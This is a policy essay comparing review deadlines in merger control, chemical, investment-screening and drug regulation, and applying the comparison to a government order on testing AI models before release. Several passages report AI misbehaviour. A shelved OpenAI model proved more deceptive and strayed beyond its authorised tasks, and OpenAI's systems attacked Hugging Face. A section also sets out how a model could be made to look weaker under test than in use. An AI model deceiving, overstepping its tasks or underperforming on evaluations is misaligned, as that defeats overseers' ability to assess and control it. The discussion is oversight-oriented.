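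*How Effective is European Merger Control?* (Duso, Gugler and Yurtoglu, 2011) tested whether the Commission's decisions removed the harm from mergers. If competitors' shares rise when a merger is announced because investors expect higher prices, an effective decision should reverse that rise. Only prohibitions did so completely. Conditions reversed part of the rise on average, and worked better when the Commission imposed them in the first stage of review than in the second. Cases settled in the first stage probably have simpler problems, so this doesn't show that quick reviews produce better conditions.

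The economist John Kwoka's 2015 book, *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, used actual prices instead, combining earlier studies of several dozen completed American mergers. Prices rose after most of these mergers, including some that the agencies had cleared with conditions. The average increase was roughly 7%. Kwoka concluded that the agencies had been too lenient.

Two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, replied that his sample was small and his statistical methods unsound. The choice of mergers is a particular problem because researchers tend to study deals that looked worrying at the time. The share of those deals that raised prices therefore can't serve as a false clearance rate for all mergers. Studying prices after mergers also can't yield a false objection rate, because a blocked merger has no post-merger prices.

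These studies measure errors in merger control as a whole and do not isolate the effect of time limits. None compares similar deals reviewed under different deadlines. The closest thing to a test would be the EU's 2004 reform, which replaced limits of one and four months with the present system of working days and extensions. Serdarević and Teplý, in *The Efficiency of EU Merger Control During the Period 1990–2008*, used share prices to study that reform. But the reform also changed the legal test for blocking a merger, so even a clear improvement in decisions couldn't be attributed to the new time limits.

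### Clearance with conditions

Conditions are attractive when time is short, because officials don't have to choose between blocking a product and letting it through unchanged. In June 2025, for example, the FTC let Alimentation Couche-Tard buy petrol stations from a rival on condition that it sold 35 of them. A sale like this is fairly easy to verify, because officials only need to check whether the stations have a new owner.

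Promises about conduct are harder to check, because officials have to keep watching for as long as the promise lasts. For example, when Omnicom and Interpublic, two of the largest advertising agencies, merged, they promised not to coordinate with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' politics.

Some conditions also leave companies with work to do after the deal. When Hewlett Packard Enterprise bought Juniper Networks, the Justice Department gave it six months after the settlement to find a buyer for part of its business, although the agencies had long insisted on having a buyer first. If it finds no buyer, the merger has already happened and the problem that the sale was meant to fix remains.

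A less obvious danger is that an agency able to delay a deal can extract conditions it has no good grounds for. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog post, the FTC under President Biden allowed two oil mergers, Chevron with Hess and ExxonMobil with Pioneer, only if the heads of the acquired companies stayed off the buyers' boards. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented and now chairs the agency, accused his colleagues of threatening to delay the $53 billion Chevron deal when they had no plausible case against it. The commission unanimously cancelled both conditions in July 2025, but by then Trump had fired its two Democratic members.

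A company losing millions with each week of delay may accept almost any condition to end the wait, so its consent is poor evidence that the condition was needed.

### New chemicals: silence is no longer enough

In 2016 Congress changed what happens when the review period for a new industrial chemical runs out, which allows a rare before-and-after comparison. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it began making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the review to 180 days for good reason. If it took no action by the deadline, the company could start production.

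Since June 2016 the EPA has had to make a finding on every new chemical. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can start making it. If it finds a possible risk, or lacks the information to judge, it has to issue an order that restricts or forbids the chemical. If the EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but it still has to make a finding, and the company can't start until it does.

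Delays grew quickly, and the number of chemicals under review rose from its usual level of around 300 to about 600 by January 2017. The EPA cleared that backlog within months, but losing the fee was evidently not enough to make it meet its deadlines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the EPA had finished fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days since 2017, and partly blamed poor workforce planning.

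Restrictions also became more common. The same auditors had reported in 2005 that the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 (11%) of the 32,000 new chemicals submitted until then. In the first years after the change, the EPA restricted most of the chemicals that completed the review. That share later fell after the EPA changed its policy on when an order was necessary.

The new default was only one cause of this. Congress also told the EPA to consider a chemical's foreseeable uses as well as its intended ones, and to ignore costs when judging risk, so officials had more to do for each chemical even if they started on the first day. Nobody has shown how much harm the extra restrictions prevented. Some of the delayed chemicals would have replaced older, more dangerous ones, so delaying them did harm.

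Still, the effect was in the direction one would expect. Once chemicals could no longer go ahead simply because the agency hadn't responded in time, they queued for review by an understaffed agency that would previously have let them through.

Under the old system, EPA staff screened every notice and dropped most of them from further review within weeks. When the agency said nothing about a chemical, its staff had often looked at it and seen nothing alarming. But companies and the public couldn't tell these cases from ones the staff hadn't got round to reviewing. That is another reason for AI testers to put in writing what they haven't tested, along with any serious concern.

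### When the window closes on an AI model

Executive Order 14409 is more permissive than any of these systems. A merger official who finds a problem on day 29 can extend the waiting period by asking for documents and can later go to court. An AI tester under the order can only tell the developer about a problem, and objecting has no more legal effect than saying nothing.

The government has other powers, however, such as the export controls it imposed on Anthropic's models on 12 June. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week but limited the more capable Mythos 5 to a select group. It took both offline completely after receiving a directive to keep them from foreign nationals. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the directive did not specify the security concerns. Anthropic added that the government should be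 able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

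This was clearance with conditions, but it came after the release. Anthropic is now in a similar position to a company that closed its merger after an FTC warning letter, but it has more reason to worry because the government has already acted once. The episode also raises the same doubt as the Chevron case. A company whose main products are offline will agree to a lot, and outsiders can't tell which of these conditions the risks justified. Most of the conditions are promises about conduct, so someone will have to keep checking compliance.

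Critics with different politics see this as an approval system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order was really setting up involuntary preapproval, and that events in June proved it. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to make that power explicit and temporary, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

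A temporary power would reverse the default. A stop would expire unless officials could justify it, so a developer wouldn't have to wait indefinitely for an agency to change its mind. The power would work best if officials could also use it before a release, when testers have found a serious problem and need another two weeks. Under the present order, officials have no option between making a request and imposing export controls.

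### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release gives testers another way to deal with uncertainty when the window ends. The developer offers the model first to a small group, then to more customers, and only later to everyone. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and release to the order's "trusted partners" is a similar first stage.

The method suits models that stay on the developer's own servers. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours, whereas competition officials say a merged company is extremely hard to break up. The method doesn't suit downloadable models, which nobody can recall, so there is good reason to have different defaults for the two kinds of model. Silence from the government might be enough for a limited release on the developer's servers, while a developer that planned to publish a highly capable model for download would wait for an explicit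 answer. The order rules out making that wait compulsory, so at present it would have to be voluntary.

A limited release can also produce evidence that laboratory tests can't, such as how a model behaves over weeks of real work. But vetted security firms are the users least likely to misuse it, so two weeks with them without an incident would be some evidence of the model's reliability but very little evidence of what criminals would do with it.

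Each stage of a staged release needs its own rule for what happens when time runs out. If officials have no deadline for answering, as with OpenAI's preview, their silence can block the release even though nobody has formally refused anything.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The best-known case since the order of a developer holding back a model over its test results is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. As far as the public record shows, the government's time limit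 played no part in the decision.

For this model, OpenAI applied a stricter default than the government's, since failing the company's own tests was enough to stop the release. Unlike any outside tester, OpenAI could examine the model throughout training and act without first proving its case to anyone. The delay was fairly short because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

Relying on this to happen every time would be a mistake, because OpenAI wrote the standard and can change it, and a company under more pressure from competitors might interpret the same results more leniently. A government review under the order might not have caught the problem either, because the order defines covered models by their cyber capabilities and the reported faults were deception and overstepping instructions.

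## Withdrawal, refiling and other ways filers use the clock

A company that needs more time in a review can sometimes get it by withdrawing its filing and submitting it again. This is common in American investment screening, where companies withdrew and refiled about a quarter of all full filings in 2025. Refiling could be a way of gaming the review, or a sensible extension that both sides want.

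### The investment-screening clock

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has 45 days to review a full filing, called a notice, after accepting it. If it needs longer, it can open an investigation of up to 45 more days, which it can extend once by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If CFIUS then refers the deal to the President, he has 15 days to decide. Under these limits, a case can take at most 120 days.

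Companies can instead submit a short form, called a declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days, though the answer may not be a decision. CFIUS reported 140 declarations for 2025. It cleared 92, and in 47 others it asked for a full notice or said it couldn't reach a conclusion from the short form. Those companies could then face the full process after already waiting 30 days.

The committee uses nearly all the time it has. Cases that closed in the first stage in 2025 took a median of 45 days, the limit for that stage. Cases that closed in an investigation took a median of 91 days, one more than the limit, because a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday moves to the next business day.

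Between October 2025 and April 2026, government shutdowns paused deadlines in active cases for a total of more than 120 days, about as long as the longest review the law allows.

At the end of an investigation, the committee can clear the deal, with or without security conditions, or refer it to the President. Both the committee and the companies have reasons to avoid a referral. The committee has to keep filings confidential, but the President must announce his decision publicly and may block the deal. Between 2016 and 2025, companies filed 2,263 notices and withdrew 555, while Presidents decided only nine cases.

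### How refiling restarts the clock

To withdraw a notice, a company must ask in writing and give its reasons. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Withdrawal of notices*, the committee ordinarily agrees. It can set a date for the new filing and impose interim protections. The refiled notice counts as a new one, so the committee gets another 45 days for a review and 45 for an investigation.

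The company usually pays no second fee for refiling. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Refilings* (2020), it may have to pay again only if the committee has to consider new information because the deal has changed materially or because the company left out or misstated something important.

Refiling can make a slow case look quick. Suppose a company withdraws on day 88, refiles a week later and is cleared 44 days after that. It has waited 139 days, but the second notice took only 44. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) warns that the official statistics count days on the statutory clock, which can differ from the real length of a case.

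### Refiling before and after the 2018 reform

A 2018 law, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, lengthened the first stage from 30 days to 45 for notices filed from mid-August 2018. In the table below, the figures up to 2023 come from CFIUS's *Covered Transactions, Withdrawals, Presidential Decisions 2008-2023*, which corrects some older reports. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from CFIUS's later annual reports, except the number of deals abandoned over security in 2024, which comes from Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Releases 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

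| Year | Notices filed | Investigations opened | Notices withdrawn | Notices refiled | Refiled, as a share of notices | Deals abandoned over security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 147 | 52 | 12 | 7 | 5% | 2 |
| 2015 | 143 | 67 | 13 | 9 | 6% | 3 |
| 2016 | 172 | 79 | 27 | 15 | 9% | 5 |
| 2017 | 237 | 172 | 74 | 44 | 19% | 24 |
| 2018 | 229 | 158 | 66 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| 2019 | 231 | 113 | 30 | 18 | 8% | 8 |
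| 2020 | 187 | 88 | 29 | 21 | 11% | 7 |
| 2021 | 272 | 130 | 74 | 63 | 23% | 9 |
| 2022 | 286 | 163 | 88 | 68 | 24% | 12 |
| 2023 | 233 | 128 | 57 | 43 | 18% | 9 |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 49 | 42 | 20% | 4 |
| 2025 | 207 | 114 | 61 | 51 | 25% | 7 |

Each row covers notices filed in that year, even if the company refiled the next year. The last column leaves out deals that companies dropped for commercial or other reasons. A deal with two notices counts twice. In 2025, 48 of the 207 notices were refilings (37 replaced notices from the same year and 11 replaced notices from 2024), so the committee received notices for about 159 new deals.

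The longer first stage made investigations less common. In its report on 2018, CFIUS says 76% of notices filed before the change went to an investigation, compared with 53% filed after. Winston & Strawn's *Takeaways from CFIUS's Annual Report for 2020* attributes the drop in 2019 partly to the extra days and partly to the Treasury's push to clear more deals in the first stage.

However, the reform may not have saved companies any time. Easy cases, those that closed in the first stage, took a median of 30 days under the old limit and 45 under the new one. If every case used its full time, which is close to what the medians show, the average would have risen from about 64 days (24% of cases at 30 days and 76% at 75) to about 69 (47% at 45 days and 53% at 90). A government that lengthens a window for difficult cases should therefore expect easy ones to take longer too, unless officials have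 some reason to finish those early.

The reform did not end refiling either. The share of notices that companies refiled fell to 8% in 2019, but rose above 20% again by 2021 and reached its highest level in 2025. It had been only 5–9% between 2014 and 2016, when the limits were shorter. Something other than the length of the limits must explain most of these changes.

One likely cause is the short form. Since 2020, companies have been able to use it for any deal, and those with simple deals have the most reason to, which leaves a higher share of difficult deals among the full notices. If we count declarations as well, companies refiled notices in about 15% of all filings in 2025 (51 of 347). This is still more than double the 2015 rate, but it is lower than the 19% of 2017. (Some deals appear in the 2025 total twice, since a company may file a notice after an unsuccessful declaration.)

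Companies abandoned 24 deals over security concerns in 2017 and 7 in 2025. The committee and the companies may have become better at agreeing on conditions, or companies may have stopped proposing the deals most likely to fail.

### Nippon Steel and US Steel

The best-known recent case lasted far longer than 120 days. Japan's Nippon Steel announced on 18 December 2023 that it would buy US Steel for $14.9 billion. At the end of August 2024 the committee wrote to the companies about its security concerns. In September it let them refile, which allowed up to 90 more days of review and moved the decision past the November presidential election.

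The committee referred the deal to President Biden on 23 December without agreeing on what he should do. He blocked it on 3 January 2025, within the 15-day limit for his decision but more than a year after the companies announced the deal.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered a new review of the deal, which eventually went ahead with a national security agreement, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *CFIUS Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2024 Released*. It closed on 18 June, exactly 18 months after the announcement.

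The September refiling suited both sides. The companies risked a refusal and needed time to change the committee's mind. The administration also had a reason to wait, because US Steel is based in Pennsylvania, a swing state, and a decision either way could have lost votes. It is therefore hard to tell from a company's formal request for more time who wanted the delay.

### Refiling and timing agreements in merger review

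American merger law allows a more limited form of refiling. A buyer can withdraw its notification before the first 30 days end and refile within two business days without paying a new fee. It can do this only once, and only if the deal has not changed materially. The agency then gets a second 30 days (15 for a cash tender offer).

The buyer withdraws and refiles to avoid a second request and months of more review. If officials have only a few questions left on day 28, another month may be enough to answer them. If they still have serious doubts after that, they can issue the second request, and the companies have lost a month. The rule allows only one free refiling, so companies can't keep renewing the 30 days to put off a decision.

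Later in a merger review, officials can get more time through timing agreements. Under the FTC's 2018 model agreement, companies agree to wait 60 to 90 days after complying with a second request, instead of the 30 the law requires.

A company might agree to give officials more time because officials who have to decide before they have read the documents may sue just to be safe. With more time, they may drop the case or settle it. But they still have to use that time, as the Speedway case shows.

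### Gaming the clock or extending it by agreement

The high rate of refiling in investment screening has two possible explanations. Companies may be manipulating the deadline, for instance by answering questions slowly and refiling when the committee is about to decide against them. Or refiling may serve as an informal extension that both companies and officials use when they are close to an agreement but out of time.

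If we knew who proposed each refiling, what new information arrived afterwards and how the case ended, we could tell whether companies were exploiting the time limit or agreeing with officials to extend the review. Companies exploiting the limit would tend to propose the refiling themselves and add little new information. If the extensions were agreed, officials would often suggest refiling, and many cases would end in a clearance with conditions that the parties had still been negotiating when time ran out.

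The public record does little to show whether the company or the government first wanted a withdrawal, because the rules require the company to make the request in either case. The committee has the companies' written reasons but keeps them confidential. Some lawyers' accounts suggest that the pressure often comes from the government. White & Case's *CFIUS Publishes 2015 Annual Report and 2016 Statistics* reports that buyers in several Chinese deals were "forced" to withdraw and refile to allow time to resolve security concerns. Covington's *New CFIUS Report Reinforces Understanding of Trends That Led to FIRRMA* (2019) describes a committee increasingly overwhelmed by its cases in 2017, the year refiling rose sharply.

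Of the 388 CFIUS withdrawals from 2019 to 2025, 381 came after an investigation had begun. In most of the 2025 cases, the committee had told the companies that their deal posed a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider the committee's conditions. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2024 CFIUS Annual Report* (2025) gives the same main reason for 2024. This sounds like negotiation, although a stalling company could give the same explanation.

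Only partial data are public on how refiled cases end. According to White & Case, companies refiled eight of the 13 notices withdrawn in 2015 (the Treasury later counted nine), and the committee approved all eight. A company that knew its deal was hopeless would probably not have refiled, so we would expect a high approval rate under either explanation.

Of the 207 notices in 2025, the committee cleared 15 with security conditions and rejected 3, companies withdrew 10 and abandoned the deals, and the President blocked 2. Even if all 30 of these were refilings, at least 18 of that year's 48 refilings were either cleared without conditions or withdrawn and refiled again. If the committee cleared a refiling without conditions, the extra time presumably helped to answer its questions. But when companies refile repeatedly, the time limit barely restricts the length of the review. The published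 figures don't show how many of the refilings had each outcome.

The committee can also formally extend its deadline, but it seldom does. It used the 15-day extension twice in 2024 and eight times in 2025, compared with 93 refilings over the two years. The extension requires extraordinary circumstances and high-level approval, and it adds less time than a refiling, which can add 90 days. In *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, the law firm Wiley links the eight extensions in 2025 to pressure from the shutdowns.

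Officials seem to think some companies reply too slowly. In April 2024 the Treasury proposed normally giving companies three business days to respond to proposed security conditions. Companies and their advisers objected that the committee's drafts sometimes reflected a poor understanding of the business, and that firms in a hurry might accept terms they hadn't properly analysed. One suggested giving the committee its own deadline for proposing conditions. Under the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), officials can set a limit of three business days or more when they think a case needs it.

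After the rule took effect in late December 2024, the share of notices that companies refiled rose from 20% to 25%. The shutdowns make 2025 an unusual year, and the committee may rarely have used its new power. Still, if slow replies were the main cause of refiling and officials had used the power widely, we would expect the share to have fallen.

Most refilings are therefore probably extensions by agreement. A company with an unfinished deal also has little reason to stall, since it can't get clearance by letting the time limit expire, and every extra month keeps its money and plans on hold.

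If the deal has already closed, the buyer owns the business throughout the review, so delay harms it much less and may even benefit it. Comments on the 2024 rule made this point and recommended temporary protections during the review. The committee can also start a review itself. In 2023 the Treasury filed its own notice after companies declined to refile one that the committee had rejected, according to Morrison Foerster's *Key Points from the 2023 CFIUS Annual Report*.

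An AI review would work better with an open extension than an unofficial one. Either side could request a single extension of fixed length, and officials would record who asked, what was still missing and what they learned in the extra time. They could publish yearly totals without naming companies or models. After a few years, outsiders would have the kind of evidence that is missing for investment screening.

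### How AI developers could use the clock

AI developers have more to gain than foreign investors from delaying a review until its time limit expires, because they can then release their models. The tactics below are inferred from those incentives, not from any particular developer's known conduct. Developers can also do some of these things for innocent reasons, so a good rule shouldn't depend on proving intent.

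**Submitting close to a fixed launch date.** The American window is counted back from the release to trusted partners, so a developer could fix that date, promise the model to customers, and give officials access five days beforehand. If testers then found a problem, they would have to ask for a costly delay. A model may also arrive late simply because training took longer than planned.

To counter this, the review period would start on the day testers receive a complete submission. Since the order doesn't allow mandatory preclearance, this would have to work like a merger timing agreement. The developer would promise not to release the model outside the company for 30 days after that date. If it released the model early, officials would record how many days they had and which tests they hadn't finished.

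**Splitting an upgrade into small releases.** Suppose a new review is required only when a model's score on an agreed hacking benchmark rises by more than 5 points. A developer could release five updates that each add 4 points. The final model would score 20 points higher than the one officials tested, but no update would have triggered a review.

Officials should measure each update against the last version they fully reviewed, as with changes made during a review. In the example, the second update would bring the total to 8 points and trigger a new review. American merger law similarly counts the shares a buyer already owns together with those it is about to buy.

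Developers also have good reasons to release updates separately. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that a 30-day hold on a new model could leave customers with a known security flaw for an extra month, even though a fix exists. Developers should be able to release such a fix on its own after a short check, as long as it doesn't also make the model noticeably more capable.

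**Staying just under the threshold.** The order's cyber threshold is secret, so a developer can't aim just below it with confidence, but it can learn roughly where the threshold is by asking about several models. If officials decide that a model scoring 60 on the developer's own tests isn't covered but one scoring 70 is covered, the threshold is probably between those scores. The developer could then submit its next model with weak tools, so that it scores 62, and add better tools after release.

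A developer that stays under the threshold by making its model less dangerous has done what the government wanted. The rule should catch only models that look weaker in the test than they will be in use. Officials should test each model with the best tools that users could reasonably connect to it, and test it again if new tools appear. They could also give models just below the threshold a shorter review, perhaps of one week, so that developers gain less by staying under it.

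**Using a model internally or with partners first.** The order does not limit how long a developer may use a model inside the company before giving the government access. A model that is good at hacking could spend months writing the developer's software and running on its networks before the review began. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems shows that a model can do damage outside the company before its release.

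For these risks, the review should start when the developer first lets a model do real work with access to important systems, even if no customer has it yet. The developer would then notify officials and give them access to the model. Temporary limits would apply to what the model could do, much like the protections CFIUS can impose on a deal that has already closed. Officials would still need to test the final version before release.

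The trusted-partner stage needs a rule too. If officials kept their access until the public release, they could use this stage for slower tests. But a developer could keep adding partners until most of its large customers had the model, without announcing a public release. To prevent this, the agreement could cap the number of partners and treat any release beyond that cap as public.

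## Surges in filings and shortages of reviewers

An agency with a fixed review window can't use spare staff time from quiet months to review filings that arrive in busy ones. Suppose ten officials handle 12 filings a year and must finish each within 20 working days. If one filing arrives every month, it can get up to 200 person-days of work. If four arrive together every four months, each can get only 50, and the officials have little to review for most of the year. Without a fixed window, the officials could spread the work out, but some filers would wait much longer.

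Some surges occur because companies file at the same time, and others because officials try to finish many cases before the same date. The best evidence on the second kind comes from drug approval.

### Drug approvals before the holidays

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines 3,312 drug applications that the FDA approved between January 1980 and September 2016, along with 4,871 approvals in the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea up to June 2014.

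December accounted for 18.6% of all these approvals, when an even spread over the year would give it about 8%. Its share was 15% in the United States and 21% elsewhere. Approvals also rose towards the end of each month. American officials approved 45.5% more drugs after the 20th than in the earlier ten-day periods, and the figure for the other countries was 50.5%. (The last period is slightly longer in most months, but that explains only a few points of the difference.)

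National holidays had a similar effect. Approvals rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving and in the three Asian countries before Lunar New Year, and neither rise appeared in the other countries. The Asian result is statistically weak, and it oddly includes Japan, where people celebrate New Year on 1 January.

Cohen and colleagues think these surges happen because officials want to finish pending work before a break or a new year. Formal deadlines don't explain the pattern, because the FDA's targets run from the date of each application and so fall throughout the year. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), a summary of the research, points out that if these targets caused the surges, approvals would bunch at set intervals after companies applied. The FDA's financial year doesn't explain the pattern either, because it ends in September.

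Abolishing legal time limits would therefore not end these surges. AI testers with no official deadline might still hurry to finish a report before Christmas.

### Rushed reviews or riskier drugs

Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported side effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The estimates were similar in the United States and the EU, though the American one was less certain. After adjusting for how widely doctors prescribed each drug, the American estimates imply roughly 24% more reported deaths for December drugs and about 29% more reports of serious harm, including hospitalisations and disabilities.

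Cohen and colleagues also found that drugs approved in December had more reported side effects in years when December was especially busy. When December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, each drug approved that month had about 10% more reported side effects in the United States, and the result in the EU was similar. But they couldn't see when officials rejected applications, so they judged the workload from approvals alone.

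As with approvals near a formal deadline, the drugs themselves might have been riskier. The researchers tested this in several ways:

- They adjusted for the disease, the size of the market and whether the drug had priority status. December drugs still did worse.
- They checked whether officials saved unusual drugs for the end of the year. December drugs were no more likely to have a new type of chemical structure or to be the first to act on a particular target in the body.
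- They checked whether companies timed their applications to get a lax December review. Drugs whose FDA deadline fell in December had no more side effects than others.

These checks make it less likely that riskier drugs explain the whole difference. However, none of them would detect an ambiguous safety result that kept officials arguing until December, and Carpenter's studies have the same weakness.

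One of the study's own comparisons also gives some reason to doubt its findings. American officials have no obvious reason to hurry before Lunar New Year, so drugs they approved in the week before it should look normal. These drugs had a normal total number of reported side effects, but about 67% more reported deaths and a similar excess of serious reports, both statistically significant. Few drugs are approved in any one week, so a handful of unusual ones could be responsible. The same could be true of the estimated excess of over 200% in reported deaths for drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving.

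The study's estimates may also be less certain than reported. It counts a drug once for each disease it treats, so one dangerous drug can appear several times in the data. The statistical method accounts for similarities between drugs for the same disease, but not for these repeats. The surge in approvals is well established and the harm is plausible, but I would put much less weight on the estimated size of the harm.

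The researchers estimate that rushed December reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the EU. For the lower figure, they multiply 77 December drugs by 1,200 reports per drug and by the 20% excess, which gives about 18,500 extra reports. In the American data, 7.6% of reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths. The estimate relies on voluntary reports, so the true number could be well outside this range. The researchers also couldn't measure how many patients benefited from getting these drugs sooner.

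### Smoothing approvals and taking a second look

Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies. Regulators could limit the approvals in any month to twice the monthly average for the previous 11 months. Or they could hold drugs approved in a surge for a final check, for example in early January, before letting companies sell them.

The limit would do little in the United States. A typical December there has 15.07% of approvals, which is 1.95 times the 7.72% average for the other months and just within the limit. In the other countries, December has nearly three times the average, so officials would have to move some decisions. Unless they started work earlier in the year, patients would wait until January.

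The second look is more promising because it focuses on the products most likely to have had a hurried review. It would work best if the second reviewers had not worked on the original decision and had time to do more than reread the file. No regulator has tested either remedy against the problem the study describes.

Officials reviewing AI models can't spread out releases because developers choose the launch dates. But if officials knew that two launches would coincide, they could ask for access to one of the models two weeks earlier. Developers would have to share their plans in confidence, and officials would have to keep each company's dates from its rivals. It would be even easier to review models again after release, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent. Testers could keep a list of the models they reviewed during a busy month and return to them later.

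### Merger waves and crowded courts

The number of deals that companies reported to American merger officials more than doubled, from 1,637 in the 2020 fiscal year to 3,520 in fiscal 2021, according to the FTC's annual reports. Second requests rose only from 48 to 65, so the share of deals that received one fell from 3.0% to 1.9%. It fell again to 1.6% in 2022, when filings were still very high. The FTC began sending its warning letters during this surge.

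If the agencies had kept to the 2020 rate, they would have issued about 100 second requests in 2021 instead of 65. The extra deals may have been less likely to harm competition, so the difference doesn't mean the agencies missed 35 worrying deals. The rate was also low in 2018, at 2.2%, when the caseload was ordinary. These figures are consistent with busy officials looking closely at a smaller share of deals, but they can't prove it.

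American appeals courts offer a cleaner test. In the early 2000s, a change in how the government handled immigration cases sent a surge of appeals to the federal appeals courts in New York and California. *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011), by the legal scholar Bert Huang, found that judges in those courts became less likely to overturn the original decisions in ordinary civil cases, which were unrelated to the immigration appeals. The civil rulings under appeal are unlikely to have improved at just that time and in just those places, so the workload is the likelier cause.

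An AI testing body could have the same problem if a minister asked it to investigate an urgent incident. Testers would then have less time to find faults in the models already under review, even though those models would be no safer.

### Caseload and staff in investment screening

CFIUS's workload grew more slowly. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reported that the committee's cases had grown by 55% between 2011 and 2016, from 111 to 172, while the staff assigned to them had grown by 11%. Cases per staff member therefore rose by about 40%. Officials said the cases were also becoming more complex.

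The auditors found that the Treasury had not coordinated an assessment of how many staff the member agencies needed, and recommended that it do so. A case can involve several departments, so one short-staffed department can delay the others. The lack of staff probably contributed to the jump in refiling in 2017, though the cases were also changing.

AI reviews could have the same bottleneck. If the NSA finishes its cyber tests in two weeks but a smaller agency needs six to examine biological risks, hiring more people at the NSA won't shorten the review.

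### The FDA after the 2025 staff cuts

In April 2025 the health department laid off about 3,500 FDA employees. It said the cuts would spare drug reviewers, but reviewers depend on colleagues who arrange meetings, manage files and write policy. Other employees left by choice.

Some decisions were soon late. The drug company KalVista said in June that the FDA would miss its 17 June deadline for a treatment for hereditary swelling attacks because of a heavy workload and limited resources. The approval came about three weeks late. The agency also missed its April date for a Novavax vaccine, but press reports blamed intervention by political appointees, so not every delay that year was due to a lack of staff.

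The drug centre still approved 46 new drugs in 2025, compared with 50 in 2024, a fall within the usual variation between years. But the number of approvals or on-time decisions is a poor measure of whether an agency has enough staff, because overworked reviewers can meet a deadline by examining less of each application.

### Who pays for the reviewers

Filing fees can help staffing keep up with demand, since more filings bring in more money. The FDA also adjusts the total it collects in fees based on the workload it expects. Companies pay most of this total as yearly charges on drugs already on the market, which keeps the agency's income fairly steady when applications fall. For the 2026 financial year, the fee for an application with clinical data is about $4.7 million.

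Money alone doesn't solve a sudden surge in filings, because an agency can take many months to hire and train a specialist. The money also doesn't always reach the reviewers. American merger fees were as high as $2.39 million per deal in 2025, but Congress decides how much the agencies can spend. The FDA laid off staff that year despite its fee income.

The usual worry about fees is that an agency will try to please the companies that fund it. At the FDA, drug companies have more influence over the rules than over decisions on individual applications. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency loses no money directly by rejecting an application. But the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the industry before each renewal of the fees, and the companies have good reason to ask for faster reviews.

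Fees would be riskier in AI because so few developers would pay them. If five companies funded a voluntary scheme equally, one that was unhappy with a report could leave and remove a fifth of the budget. A compulsory yearly levy that developers had to pay whether or not they submitted a model would prevent this, and it wouldn't discourage them from submitting an extra version. It would need a new law, and Congress would have to let the testers spend the money.

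### How much AI testers can handle

CAISI, the American centre, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each employee cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads (an invented figure), the budget would cover about 33 people and leave nothing for computing.

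The centre has also lost staff and has no permanent leader. Its director left within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now also runs the centre. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference with the findings, but others think the arrangement could bring the centre more money and influence.

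The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without the reports, outsiders can't tell how many models it tests or how much work goes into each test. The NSA has far greater resources, but it doesn't say how many people work on AI reviews either.

Britain's AI Security Institute is better placed. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, and by that December it had tested over 30 models in about two years. That averages more than one a month, but the workload is heavier in weeks when several models arrive together.

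Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that on 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If testers had received all three models for the full 30 days, the three reviews would have started and ended on the same days. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both came out in November.

Competition may make such clusters common, since developers have a reason to respond quickly to a rival's launch. Testers should plan for their busiest month rather than an average one. They could keep standard tests ready to run, arrange in advance to borrow specialists from other agencies, and decide which models get the slower tests if they can't test every model that way. That decision should depend on each model's likely risks, not on which developer submitted first.

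### The request to let American testers go first

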